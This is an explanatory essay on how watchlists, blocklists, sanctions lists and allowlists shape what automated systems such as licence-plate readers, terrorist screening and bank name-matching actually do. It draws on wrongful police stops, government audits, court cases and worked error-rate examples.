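# When the List Is Wrong: Watchlists, Blocklists, Sanctions Lists and Allowlists as the Objectives of AI Systems

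## How a list can decide what an automated system does

Many automated systems act on a list that someone else maintains. Banks check customers' names against government lists of sanctioned people, mail servers check senders against lists of known spammers, and police cameras check number plates against lists of wanted vehicles. A list is any set of entries (people, organisations, places, files, words, addresses or tools) that a system consults to decide what to do, and its curator is the person or body that decides which entries to add or remove. Such a system can work as its builders intended and still do harm because an entry names the wrong thing, is out of date, or serves a purpose other than the curator's stated one.

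In late June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a department store in Plymouth, Minnesota, and officers with their hands on their guns shouted at the driver to get out. The driver, Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who was testing the car that week, described the stop in The Drive's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*. A different car from the same press fleet had lost its New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported the loss, but the resulting police entry listed the plate as stolen and recorded it as 34 DTM, without the two small digits in the middle. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. Cameras from Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers to police forces across the United States, read the large characters, matched them to the list and alerted the local police, who tracked the car for days before stopping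 it. An officer at the scene said police were tracking four other cars with the same pattern of plate around Minnesota that week.

### The four parts of a list-driven system

The list in this case was what American police call a hot list, a kind of watchlist. A watchlist is a list of people or things whose appearance triggers an alert or extra checks. The matcher is the part of a system, often an AI model, that decides whether something corresponds to an entry on the list. In Plymouth, it was a model that reads characters from photographs, plus a setting for how much of a plate has to match. A rule then turns a match into an action. Here the rule was part software and part police practice, since the software only sent an alert and the officers chose how to make the stop. The people who could correct the list were in California.

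Flock's defence of its product depends on keeping these parts separate. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reproduces what a company representative told Feder. The representative said the model had correctly read what it had to read: "It was asked, can you find this? And it did find that." The representative added that the car would have matched even if the middle digits had been full size, because police customers want alerts on partial plates, which are sometimes all they have to go on. On this account, comparing the whole plate with the entry was the officers' job. The defence has some merit. A witness may remember only half a plate, which is a good reason to allow partial matches, and a camera that reads 34 DTM off a plate bearing those characters has not misread them. But the defence leaves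 nobody at Flock responsible for the result, and the officers who should have caught the difference had a stolen-plate alert in front of them and a car about to leave.

The Plymouth police knew within about an hour that they had the wrong car, but they could do very little about it. The officer advised Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, because cameras in the next town would probably flag it again. According to The Drive, the alerts would stop only when the Los Angeles Police Department corrected its original report and updated Flock's system.

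Kyle Dausman, a Colorado driver, had the same trouble for longer. Wilkins recounts in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras* that the statewide crime database tied his truck's plate to a warrant for someone else. Colorado plates can contain both the letter O and the digit zero, and whoever entered the suspect's plate put in both versions, according to Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Man Keeps Getting Pulled Over by Police Thanks to a Typo*. Police in Dausman's own town worked out the mistake after two stops and suppressed the alert in their system. They had no authority over the statewide list, so every other force in Colorado went on receiving alerts. When Dausman approached the court system in the county that had issued the warrant, officials said he would need to give the suspect's name, which no agency would tell him because the case was still open. He could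 not get past the first step of redress, the procedure by which someone can learn of an entry, contest it and have it corrected.

### Why tests of the model miss the list

A little notation makes the list's role plain. Let x be what the system observes, such as a photograph of a plate. Let L be the list, m the matching model and r the rule. Then:

action = r(m(x, L))

The model takes the observation and the list and returns a match or no match, and the rule converts that into a stop, a frozen account, a blocked message or no action. If L is replaced with another list while m and r stay the same, every x that matches an entry on only one of the two lists is treated differently. A camera network that was finding stolen cars on Monday could on Tuesday be finding the cars of people who went to a political meeting, with the same accuracy and without any retraining or change to its code. A system's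 effective objective is what it brings about in practice, given its model, its rules and the lists it acts on. In the formula, this depends on L as much as on m.

Ordinary testing does not check whether the list, L, is correct. To measure a plate reader's accuracy, a developer assembles photographs and a test list, then counts how often the model correctly reports whether a plate is on the list. This test compares the model's answers with L, but not L with P, the set of things that belong on the list, such as stolen cars that police have not yet recovered. A reader that scores 99% would therefore score the same if the list contained arbitrary plate numbers.

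The same gap appears in work on controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, proposes an architecture in which every action an agent takes must pass through a single checkpoint that enforces a policy. McCann notes that the supporting proofs, which comprise 454 machine-checked theorems, guarantee only enforcement, so a system given a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* similarly criticises public safety benchmarks such as HarmBench and AgentHarm for grading a model on generic prompts and leaving out the users, data and policy of the organisation that deploys it. It proposes a small policy engine outside the model that checks each proposed action against the organisation's policy and the set of capabilities it has granted the agent. This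 is a sensible precaution when a malicious document can cause the model to ignore its instructions. But a set of granted capabilities is a list, so the remedy makes the system's conduct depend more heavily on L, which somebody still has to keep correct.

### Match error, list error, drift and capture

A match error occurs when the matcher links a person or thing to an entry about someone or something else, or misses a true match. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 on a license plate as a 2, and officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. The case appears in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a running tally by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

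A list error is an entry that fails the list's own criteria, or the omission of something that meets them. The 34 DTM entry was a list error because the plate was lost, not stolen, and because the characters did not identify one specific plate. The Plymouth stop also involved a match error, in which the system linked Feder's car to an entry about another car. The truncated entry made that false match almost certain. One incident can involve both errors, and asking which caused the other is usually useful.

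List drift is a growing gap between a list and its purpose. It happens when the world changes, nobody reviews the entries, or the curator widens the criteria. In 2018 police in Hercules, California, stopped a privacy activist at gunpoint in a rental car. Techdirt's *Deputies Sued After False ALPR Hit Leads To Guns-Out Traffic Stop* (2019) explains that the car had been stolen the month before and recovered, but either the police or the rental company had failed to have it taken off the hot list. The automated licence-plate reader (ALPR) read the plate correctly, but the entry was out of date. A copy of a list can also drift when the original is corrected and the copy is not. MotorBiscuit, citing NBC New York, describes a driver whom sheriff's deputies in Ohio stopped with guns drawn in an Avis rental car, eight months after the car had come off the list of stolen vehicles. The sheriff's office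 still had the plate listed as stolen.

It is hard to say how common this is. 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people* covers an audit of plate-reader alerts in Los Angeles, where the police department attributed most wrongful "stolen" flags to the timing of record updates. Over two months, the department's readers tracked 5,911 plates on hot lists, and officers took no action on 4,575 of them, or 77%. Some of the alerts they didn't act on may have been correct, so the 77% is not an error rate. A stale entry on other lists can do far more harm than a frightening traffic stop. Press reports partly blame outdated intelligence for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

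List capture is the use of a list for the ends of whoever controls or influences it, against its stated purpose. Misuse of license plate readers is only a near example. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) catalogues more than 100 incidents, including some in which officers used the cameras to stalk romantic partners. If an officer adds a former partner's car to a hot list so that colleagues' cameras report it, the officer has captured the list, if only for one entry. Looking up old sightings of the car is also misuse, but it doesn't change the list. The catalogue covers misuse of every sort, so its total is not a count of captured lists.

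### Missing and stale entries on blocklists and allowlists

The effect of a bad entry also depends on what the system does by default. A system using a blocklist must refuse or stop anything listed and permits everything else, while a system using an allowlist may accept or use only what is listed.

Computer-security engineers have preferred allowlists to blocklists for decades, largely because an allowlist's omissions are easier to notice. If something legitimate is missing from an allowlist, the system refuses it and whoever wanted it complains, whereas something harmful that is missing from a blocklist gets through, and often nobody finds out until the damage appears.

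When entries go out of date, however, allowlists become riskier than blocklists. If a blocklist keeps refusing something that is now harmless, the person blocked may notice. An outdated allowlist entry keeps admitting something that has changed. Suppose the owner of a web address on an allowlist lets the registration lapse, and a stranger buys it. The system still allows the address, and since no user sees an error message, nobody has reason to complain. The case for allowlists is therefore much stronger when the list is new than three years later. Watchlists fail in much the same way as blocklists, except that an outdated entry triggers an alert instead of a refusal.

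### A worked example

This invented example shows how errors in the list and errors in the matcher combine. A system screens a million people, of whom 100 should be stopped. The watchlist includes 90 of those 100, plus 50 people who do not belong on it, and all 140 are among the people screened. The matcher finds 99% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The matcher finds, on average, 89.1 of the 90 people rightly on the list and 49.5 of the 50 who are there by mistake. It also falsely matches 0.1% of the 999,860 people who are not on the list, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,138 alerts in total, 89 are correct, or about 8%. The table compares this with two improvements, a perfect matcher with the same list and a perfect list with the same matcher.

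| | As described | Perfect matcher, same list | Perfect list, same matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for people who should be stopped | 89.1 | 90 | 99 |
| Alerts for people wrongly on the list | 49.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Alerts for people not on the list | 999.9 | 0 | 999.9 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 64% | 9% |
| People missed who should be stopped | 10.9 | 10 | 1 |

With a perfect matcher, 64% of alerts are correct, because only 90 of the 140 entries belong on the list. Further work on the model can't raise that figure, since the list causes all 50 remaining false alarms and all 10 missed people. The last column shows that with a matcher this loose and targets this rare, cleaning up the list barely changes the share of correct alerts, but it does find nine or ten more of the people the system is meant to find. That share alone therefore understates how much the list matters.

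The averages also don't show how unevenly the errors are spread across people. If the system screens the same million people every day for a month, and the matcher errs at random, a person wrongly on the list can expect about 30 false alarms, compared with 0.03 for a person who is not on it. Dausman's truck was wrongly listed. Real matchers do not err entirely at random (a plate full of zeros will cause repeated errors), so the difference is smaller in practice.

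Real systems run so many checks, with so few true matches among them, that false matches accumulate. Flock's cameras take more than 20 billion readings a month. The Institute for Justice, using the company's claim to capture 93% of plates accurately, puts the misreadings at well over a billion a month. *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (Hughes, 2026) uses a claimed accuracy of 99% and arrives at 200 million. Most of these misreadings will do no harm, because a misread plate causes an alert only if the wrong characters match an entry on the list.

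Officers can catch a camera's misreading by looking at the plate before a stop, which probably explains the gap between two other figures from the Institute for Justice. In Roseville, California, cameras had misread the plate in 71% of 1,427 alerts over two years, but machine errors accounted for only about a third of the 27 wrongful stops the institute reviewed nationwide. The rest came from people who entered wrong information or misinterpreted an alert. Los Angeles policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, and although the audit there found that they often do not, even occasional checks will catch some misreadings. Looking at the plate doesn't reveal a bad entry, however, because the plate on the car matches the one on the list, so this check moves the system towards the middle column of the table but no further. The evidence is thin, because the 27 cases come from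 news reports and court records, and the institute's human-error group mixes bad entries with officers' misjudgements.

### Is this only a problem of data quality?

In AI research, alignment is the question of whether a system behaves as the people who design or run it intend. Envisioning's glossary entry *Alignment Failure* (2026) describes a failure of alignment as a system pursuing goals or behaviours that diverge from human intent. A specification states what a system should do and what it must not do. It may be a written document, a program, or the score that a model learns to maximise during training. A system can satisfy its specification and still defeat the intention behind it if the specification omits something or gets something wrong.

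A sceptic will say that none of this applies to a mistyped number plate, because the clerk simply made a mistake and the database needs better checks. On this view, calling the error a failure of alignment makes a routine problem sound profound. The forum post *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment"* illustrates the worry with an invented incident in which a navigation app causes a 14-mile traffic jam after an update. Several changes in the update interact, including a stronger preference for routes with few turns and a traffic model that takes in collisions reported on social media. If that is misalignment, then so is nearly any software fault, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another.

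A list of whom or what to act on is part of a system's objective, unlike a map or a weather feed, because it determines the goal the system pursues. The navigation app uses collision reports for a goal it already has, getting drivers to their destinations quickly, and false reports make it do that job badly. An entry on a hot list determines which car the police go after, so a system given the wrong plate does a different job, and does it well. A better navigation model may learn to discount a doubtful collision report, but a better matcher makes a bad list more harmful. In the worked example, raising the share of listed people the matcher finds from 50% to 99% raises the number of wrongly listed people it flags from 25 to about 50.

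The sceptic is partly right. The 34 DTM entry was a data-entry mistake, and an ordinary check on the form might have caught it, though the form would also have had to accept the partial plates that police enter on purpose. Data-quality tools are the right remedy for many list errors. They do not help with capture, or with criteria that have widened over the years, because in those cases the entry is what the curator intended and will pass any accuracy check. The reply to the sceptic also does not show that anything is wrong with the model. The model in Plymouth had no aims of its own that anyone needed to correct, and many researchers reserve the word "alignment" for what a model is itself trying to do.

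Existing usage does not settle whether this is an alignment problem. The AI Incident Database lists the Hercules stop as *Incident 248*, so at least one catalogue of harms from AI includes a case in which the machine read the plate correctly. The Next Web would call the problem one of governance, not alignment. Another forum post, *Alignment Is Not What a Model Has*, comes closer by locating alignment in how a system orients itself towards objectives while it is running, but it is about conversational pressure, not the contents of a database. There is no established name for a system that pursues the wrong thing because its list is wrong, and treating this as an alignment problem is an inference from cases like these. Unlike the label "data quality", that inference makes whoever writes the system's specification responsible for the list as well, including who may add to it and when an entry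 lapses.

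## The US terrorist watchlist: wrong entries, stale entries and appeals

The US government's terrorist watchlist has safeguards that police hot lists usually lack, including written criteria, two rounds of review before an entry takes effect, and a complaints procedure. Wrong and outdated entries have still stayed on it for years, and the people named in them have rarely been able to find out.

The FBI has run the list since 2003, when President George W. Bush ordered the government to merge at least a dozen lists kept by federal agencies. The office in charge was the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, when the FBI renamed it the Threat Screening Center. A 2007 audit by the Department of Justice's inspector general found 724,442 records, almost five times as many as three years earlier. By the end of 2023 there were at least 1.8 million, according to a Senate committee report covered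 by The Washington Times (2023). Most people on the list are foreign citizens. Reason magazine puts the number of Americans at fewer than 10,000 at the start of President Trump's second term.

### From a nomination to the airport and the roadside

An entry begins when an intelligence or federal law enforcement agency nominates someone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025). If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the supporting intelligence in a classified database and passes identifying details to the screening centre. The FBI handles purely domestic cases itself and sends them to the screening centre. The screening centre then accepts or rejects each nomination.

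The usual test for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, have been, intend to be, or are helping with it. A conviction would require far more evidence, but a low bar makes some sense for a list that mostly prompts a closer look. The No Fly List, a subset that keeps people off aircraft, also requires a specific threat, such as an attack on a plane or on US soil. People on either of two "selectee" lists get extra searches at airports. Another category, "watchlist exceptions", covers people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion test but have some connection with someone who does.

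The centre sends copies of the list to the agencies that screen people. In 2007 border officers, visa officials and the police each searched a different database with its own copy. The evidence behind an entry stays in the classified system. A police officer who stops a listed driver learns only that the driver may be dangerous and that the officer should call the centre.

It is unclear how widely the data has been copied. *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that more than 500 entities, including college police forces, had access to some of it. The report also criticises the executive branch for never disclosing who has the data and what they do with it. During a lawsuit in 2019, the government acknowledged that more than 1,400 private organisations, such as hospitals and universities, could see the version that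 the police use.

Changes to the central watchlist do not always reach the copies that other agencies use. In 2007 the FBI was entering its international suspects directly into the police database, before the other agencies had reviewed them. To avoid duplicates, the screening centre marked these records so that later changes and deletions on the central list would not pass to the police copy. An FBI unit therefore had to make every correction separately. The auditors tested 25 of the FBI's international nominations and found 16 in which identifying details differed between systems. They also found that the State Department and the border agency were slow to update their records after the centre had cleared someone. The Ohio sheriff's outdated copy of the stolen-car list was a smaller example of the same problem.

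### The audits of 2007, 2009 and 2014

The most detailed public check of individual entries is still the Inspector General's 2007 audit. Staff examined 105 records that had already gone through the centre's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38%. In 35 records, identifying details did not match across databases. Five records had the wrong instructions for handling the person, and seven had not reached every screening system that should have received them.

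That 38% is a poor guide to the list as a whole. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General chose the records by judgement, not at random, and staff had already marked about a third of the 156 records it drew for the wider exercise as having problems. The test could also miss wrong entries, because a record can match across every database and still name somebody who has nothing to do with terrorism. The auditors did look at whether people were on the appropriate list, but they mainly compared copies of the list, L, with each other, and much less often compared L with P, the set of people who belong on it.

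The centre's staff came closer to that second comparison. In September 2006 they found 2,682 records that reached no screening system. With the counterterrorism centre's help, they concluded that 2,118 of these (79%) should not have been on the list. The records probably did little harm, because no officer could see them. But the centre had no regular process for finding obsolete entries, and it did not delete these until April 2007.

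A special review of the No Fly List went much better. In July 2006 senior officials issued guidance on how to apply the list's criteria, and the centre rechecked every record against it. Six months later the list had shrunk from 71,872 records to 34,230. The centre recommended moving 22,412 records to the selectee list and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither. The auditors checked 15 of the reviewed records and found no errors, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The size of the cut also shows how much the list had depended on how officials interpreted the criteria. The government had been barring people from flights on the basis of thousands of records when, under its own criteria, properly applied, they warranted a search at most.

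Match errors were common as well. When a name seems to match, the officer calls the centre, whose staff check whether the person is the one on the list. Between December 2003 and May 2007 they handled more than 99,000 such calls, and in 43.4% of them the officer had the wrong person. Agencies were screening about 270 million people a month at the time, so only about one screening in 250,000 led to a call about the wrong person. True matches were also rare, as in the worked example.

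The telephone call is meant to catch these mistakes and generally does, although the traveller may already have missed a flight. Like an officer's visual check of a number plate, it doesn't help someone whose entry is wrong.

In 2009 the Inspector General published an audit of the FBI's part in the watchlisting process. In 15% of the terrorism investigations that the auditors sampled, agents had not nominated a subject whom FBI policy required them to list. Among closed cases, the FBI had removed the subject late in 72% and had not removed the subject at all in 8%. Late removals are unsurprising, because an agent who leaves a future attacker off the list can expect an inquiry, while one who leaves an innocent person on it for three more months will probably never hear about it. When the Inspector General looked again in 2014, the FBI had become faster at adding and removing people, though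 some delays remained.

Later reviews have focused on procedure. In December 2023 Senator Gary Peters, whose committee had produced the Senate report, wrote to the inspectors general of the agencies involved, and the committee urged them to review the whole watchlist. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025, and 23 were still open that August. The recommendations include an annual review of the Americans whom the counterterrorism centre has nominated, and time frames for dealing with removals. Both are basic precautions against stale entries, and the 2009 audit had already shown they were needed.

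### Getting off the list

Travellers who think they are on the list can apply to a redress programme at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The reply normally neither confirms nor denies that an entry exists. Officials argue that confirming an entry would expose sources and let suspects change their behaviour or destroy evidence. This argument is serious when the entry is right, but someone listed by mistake has to rebut an accusation without being told what it is.

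Even so, some applications do lead to changes in the list. GAO analysed about 20,000 applications from Americans and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Most had nothing to do with terrorism, and many of those applicants had been randomly selected for a search. Only 289 applications concerned the watchlist. In 21 of these, screeners had confused the applicant with somebody on the list. The other 268 applicants were on it, and the government removed 88 of them and moved nine to a less restrictive part, changing 36% of these entries.

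The figure is an imperfect measure of the list's error rate, because people who apply are not typical of people on the list, and some removals reflect new circumstances rather than an original mistake. But the 2007 audit found something similar, with 45% of the records examined in redress reviews needing correction or deletion. Since reviews change entries this often, the list probably contains many more that would change if someone reviewed them.

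When a traveller is mistaken for someone on the watchlist, the error is easier to correct. The Transportation Security Administration keeps a "cleared list" of travellers it has wrongly matched and gives them a number to enter when they book. Border officials create a similar override. In effect, the government has added a small allowlist to correct the matcher and left the watchlist unchanged.

A lawsuit may be the only way to learn how a wrong entry was made. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. An FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by accident. The nomination form had boxes for the lists on which a person should *not* appear, so leaving a box empty added the person to that list. The agent ticked the boxes as if they meant the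 opposite, which was not a hard mistake to make.

The government soon took Ibrahim off the No Fly List, but the State Department revoked her visa, and she could not return to the US even for her own trial. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, the government conceded that she was no threat to national security. The agent learned of his error only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, more than eight years after he made it. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup found that the government had violated her right to due process and ordered it to correct every database affected by the mistake. A consistency check like the one in 2007 would have missed the error, because the databases matched the form.

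In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 Muslim American citizens challenged the redress procedure. They described repeated searches and detentions, some at gunpoint, and believed they were on the list. In September 2019 a federal judge in Virginia, Anthony Trenga, ruled in their favour. He found that listing interfered with their freedom to travel and damaged their reputations, that the risk of error was high, and that a procedure that neither confirmed that someone was listed nor explained why was too weak to protect them.

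An appeals court reversed that ruling in March 2021. It accepted that the delays and searches were a burden, but held that they did not take away a liberty protected by the Constitution, since the plaintiffs could still travel. It also held that the government had not harmed their reputations in the legal sense, because it does not make the list public. This secrecy makes entries hard to contest, and here it also weakened the plaintiffs' claim to a right to contest them. Neither ruling decided whether any of the 23 plaintiffs belonged on the list.

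The No Fly List is different because the people on it cannot board a plane at all. Because of a 2014 court ruling in Oregon, Americans whom an airline has turned away can ask whether they are on the list and, where possible, why. GAO counted nine requests for reasons over the period it studied. By the end of that period, the government had downgraded one of the nine people, and the other eight cases were still open.

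Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, sued in 2013 over his placement on the No Fly List. By his account, FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that they could help get him off the list if he became an informant at his mosque. If that is true, agents were using the list to pressure him into informing, which is a clear case of list capture. No court has ruled on whether his account is true. In 2016 the government removed him from the list without explanation and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It later submitted a sworn statement that it would not put him back on the list based on the information then available.

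In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the government's statement did not rule out putting Fikre back on the list if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The government had never told him what he had done to be listed. The ruling prevents officials from ending a lawsuit simply by deleting the entry, but it does not give anyone a right to see the evidence.

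### When cartel members became terrorists

Changing the criteria can alter a watchlist more than mistakes do. In February 2025 the Trump administration began to designate Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. A designation officially puts a group or person on a terrorism or sanctions list. *Trump's Terrorist Designations*, a tracker run by AS/COA, a policy group on the Americas, counts about 20 designated groups in the region. The administration added the Juárez Cartel and Los Viagras in July 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates 2 more Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organizations*.

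The effect on the border statistics was immediate. During Trump's first term, officers on the Canadian and Mexican borders recorded an average of 360 encounters a year with people on the list, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They recorded 416 in May 2025 alone and 957 that September. By July 2026 they were on course for more than 12,000 in the year, 16 times as many as in any year under President Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *US on track to intercept 16 times as many suspected terrorists*.

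Rodney Scott, the head of Customs and Border Protection, told The Washington Times that this was "not a surge in new threats" and that these people had always been there. The list had grown, while the travellers and the matcher were much the same as before. Joe Kent, then director of the National Counterterrorism Center, testified that the government had added about 35,000 cartel and gang members and had kept around 6,000 of them out of the country. *President Trump’s Leadership Stops Terrorists* (2025), a release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reproduces his testimony.

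The second number may not mean 6,000 different people. Power 107's *Testimony*, a radio station's report that cites border agency data, gives 4,011 encounters with listed people in fiscal 2025 and 1,949 in the first 45 days of fiscal 2026. Those add up to 5,960, close enough to Kent's total that they may be its source. If so, the total includes people with no cartel link and counts anyone who crossed repeatedly more than once. Experts told The Washington Times that many of the older encounters were with lorry drivers on regular routes, and 922 of the 957 encounters in September 2025 took place at official crossings from Mexico.

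Whether the larger list is better depends on its purpose. In support of the change, Scott argues that the cartels have killed more Americans than many ideological terrorist groups, have command structures and use violence to intimidate. Kent argues that designation let the intelligence agencies target the cartels with tools they had previously kept for terrorism. ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* credits the entries with specific arrests, including that of a Zetas cartel member in July 2025.

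However, Tricia Bacon of American University pointed out that the government already tracked cartel members as international criminals, so border officers should have been flagging them anyway. If she is right, some of the increase is relabelling, and the arrests do not show how many suspects officers would otherwise have missed.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that often criticises government surveillance, was concerned that the new entries might include people with a relative in a cartel, or whose family had paid the cartel under threat. In other settings the government has followed connections for three steps, to associates of associates of associates. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps can reach as many as 27,000 people. There is no public evidence that the centre has applied such a rule to cartels. But its criteria already allow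 entries based on association, and cartels have a very large number of unwilling associates through extortion.

Supporters of the designations will not accept that this is list drift, because they think the list was too narrow before. Either way, the count of "known or suspected terrorists" at the border measured something different in 2026 than in 2024, so comparing the two years shows almost nothing about how the danger has changed.

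### Domestic lists and the FBI's search for AI tools

Americans at home have been wrongly listed before. In January 2026 a Senate committee published documents about a Catholic school teacher in Texas whom the FBI had put on a domestic terrorist watchlist. The Daily Signal's *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (2026) reports that agents monitored her for nearly two years based on unverified information.

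People now dispute whether the government is also keeping lists of its critics. In September 2025 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which directs agencies to counter domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the motives for such violence. Someone in Maine later recorded a federal agent telling a protester who was filming, "We have a nice little database and now you're considered a domestic terrorist."

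Tricia McLaughlin, a spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said there was "NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS". Todd Lyons, acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told Congress that there was no database tracking US citizens.

Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, argues that the denials rest on a technicality: inside the government, "watchlist" can refer specifically to the FBI's central list, so officials can keep other files on people and truthfully say they have no watchlist. Klippenstein, an independent journalist, had earlier reported on several DHS systems with code names such as Sparta and Reaper, and writes that a senior official privately confirmed they exist but insisted they are not watchlists. A contractor had also advertised for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting ICE, whose duties included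 nominating people.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the sources are anonymous and Klippenstein concedes that the advertised job may concern only foreign criminals. Lyons's denial, if accurate, covers more than the word "watchlist". Whatever it is called, Sparta is a watchlist in the sense used here if an entry in it leads to a stop or a search. Nobody has yet shown publicly whether it does.

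The government's security case is mostly about people other than American protesters. Kent told Congress that the counterterrorism centre had identified about 18,000 known or suspected terrorists who entered the country under Biden. Kent also cited the Afghan accused of shooting two National Guard members in Washington in November 2025, one of whom died, and a plot linked to Islamic State that the FBI had broken up in Michigan. These are good reasons to keep a list and to worry about omissions from it, but they do not help much in deciding whether an American protester should be on one.

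In March 2026 the FBI published a request for information asking companies what software they could offer the screening centre. Reason, which obtained the documents, reported that the centre wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. But in the passage Reason quotes, the software would compare new data with existing records to "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems", which sounds more like finding further files on a person than forecasting a crime. The request also cites a "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7", which Reason thinks is probably the 2017 directive of that name about sharing watchlist data. The FBI declined to comment, and it may not buy any software as a result of the request.

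Even on the modest reading, the software would extend AI's role from comparing travellers with the list to helping decide what the list contains. It would also use existing records to judge what is relevant, so a mistaken record like Ibrahim's could draw in information about other people who resemble her or are connected with her. The FBI wants the tool to record where each piece of data came from. That would help staff trace an error and remove any data added because of it, but only if somebody first discovered that the original entry was wrong.

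## Matching customers' names against sanctions lists

A sanctions list is a government list of people and organisations that it is illegal to deal with. The main American one is the list of "specially designated nationals", which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes in full, so anyone can check a name against it. By mid-2026 it had more than 17,000 names, according to *OFAC Screening Requirements*, a guide from the compliance software company Alessa. Banks check every customer and a great many payments against the list. Unlike a police officer with a possible match on the terrorist watchlist, a bank has to work out for itself whether it has the right person, and it may have to pay a penalty if it is wrong.

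### How a bank screens a name

The software first normalises both names, which means putting them into a common form. It changes capitals to lower case, strips out punctuation and accents, and replaces abbreviations such as "Ltd" with the full word. It then scores how similar the two names are. This is fuzzy matching, and the simplest version counts edits, meaning the letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

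similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Other methods give extra weight to the start of a name, or sort its words alphabetically so that "Karimov Yusuf" matches "Yusuf Karimov". OFAC's search tool uses two scores, one for the name's characters and one for its sound.

If the score reaches a threshold, the software raises an alert. OFAC (2014) does not recommend a threshold and tells users to set their own based on their risks. For each alert, a junior analyst compares the customer's details with the full list entry and either clears the alert or passes it to an investigator. If the match is genuine, the bank usually has to freeze the money in a separate interest-bearing account and tell OFAC within ten business days.

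Suppose the list contains a Yusuf Karimov, born on 14 March 1968. Two men apply for accounts. One is the listed man, whose passport spells his name Yousef Karimov. The other, Yusuf Kasimov, has nothing to do with him.

| Customer | Edits | Score | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousef Karimov (the listed man) | 2 | 86 | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Yusuf Kasimov (someone else) | 1 | 92 | Alert | Alert | No alert |

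No threshold lets the bank stop only the sanctioned man. At 80 it stops both men, at 90 it stops only the innocent one, and at 95 it stops neither.

A date of birth can tell the two men apart if the threshold is low enough. At 80, the analyst sees that Kasimov was born in 1991 and clears him, while Karimov's date matches the entry. At 90, the listed man never raises an alert, so nobody looks at his details. A third applicant named exactly Yusuf Karimov and also born in 1991 would score 100 and raise an alert at any threshold. The bank could tell him from the listed man only by checking something other than the name.

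### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report included an alert that Ramirez's name matched one in the OFAC database, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a family holiday in Mexico.

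TransUnion had sold these alerts as an extra since 2002, using software from another company, Accuity, that compared only first and last names. The Ninth Circuit appeals court noted in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) that for other items on a credit report, such as bankruptcies, TransUnion checked at least one further detail. Ramirez's report contained evidence that he was the wrong man. It named two listed people, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s, but gave Ramirez's middle initial as L and his year of birth as 1976. The salesman refused to look into it further.

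TransUnion had plenty of warning. Sandra Cortez, another car buyer, sued it over a false alert in 2005 and won. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the verdict and pointed out that TransUnion could have compared dates of birth. The court also rejected TransUnion's argument that the alerts were not part of a consumer's file because Accuity stored the data. Flock defends its plate readers with much the same argument. In October 2010 OFAC officials also wrote to TransUnion to complain that alerts without "rudimentary checks" were harming innocent people.

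TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and requiring names to be identical, where previously "Cortez" had matched "Cortes". By the Ninth Circuit's account, this cut the rate of false positives (alerts about the wrong person) from about 5% to about 0.5%. But it didn't help anyone who shared a listed person's first and last names, as Ramirez did. The company produced no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

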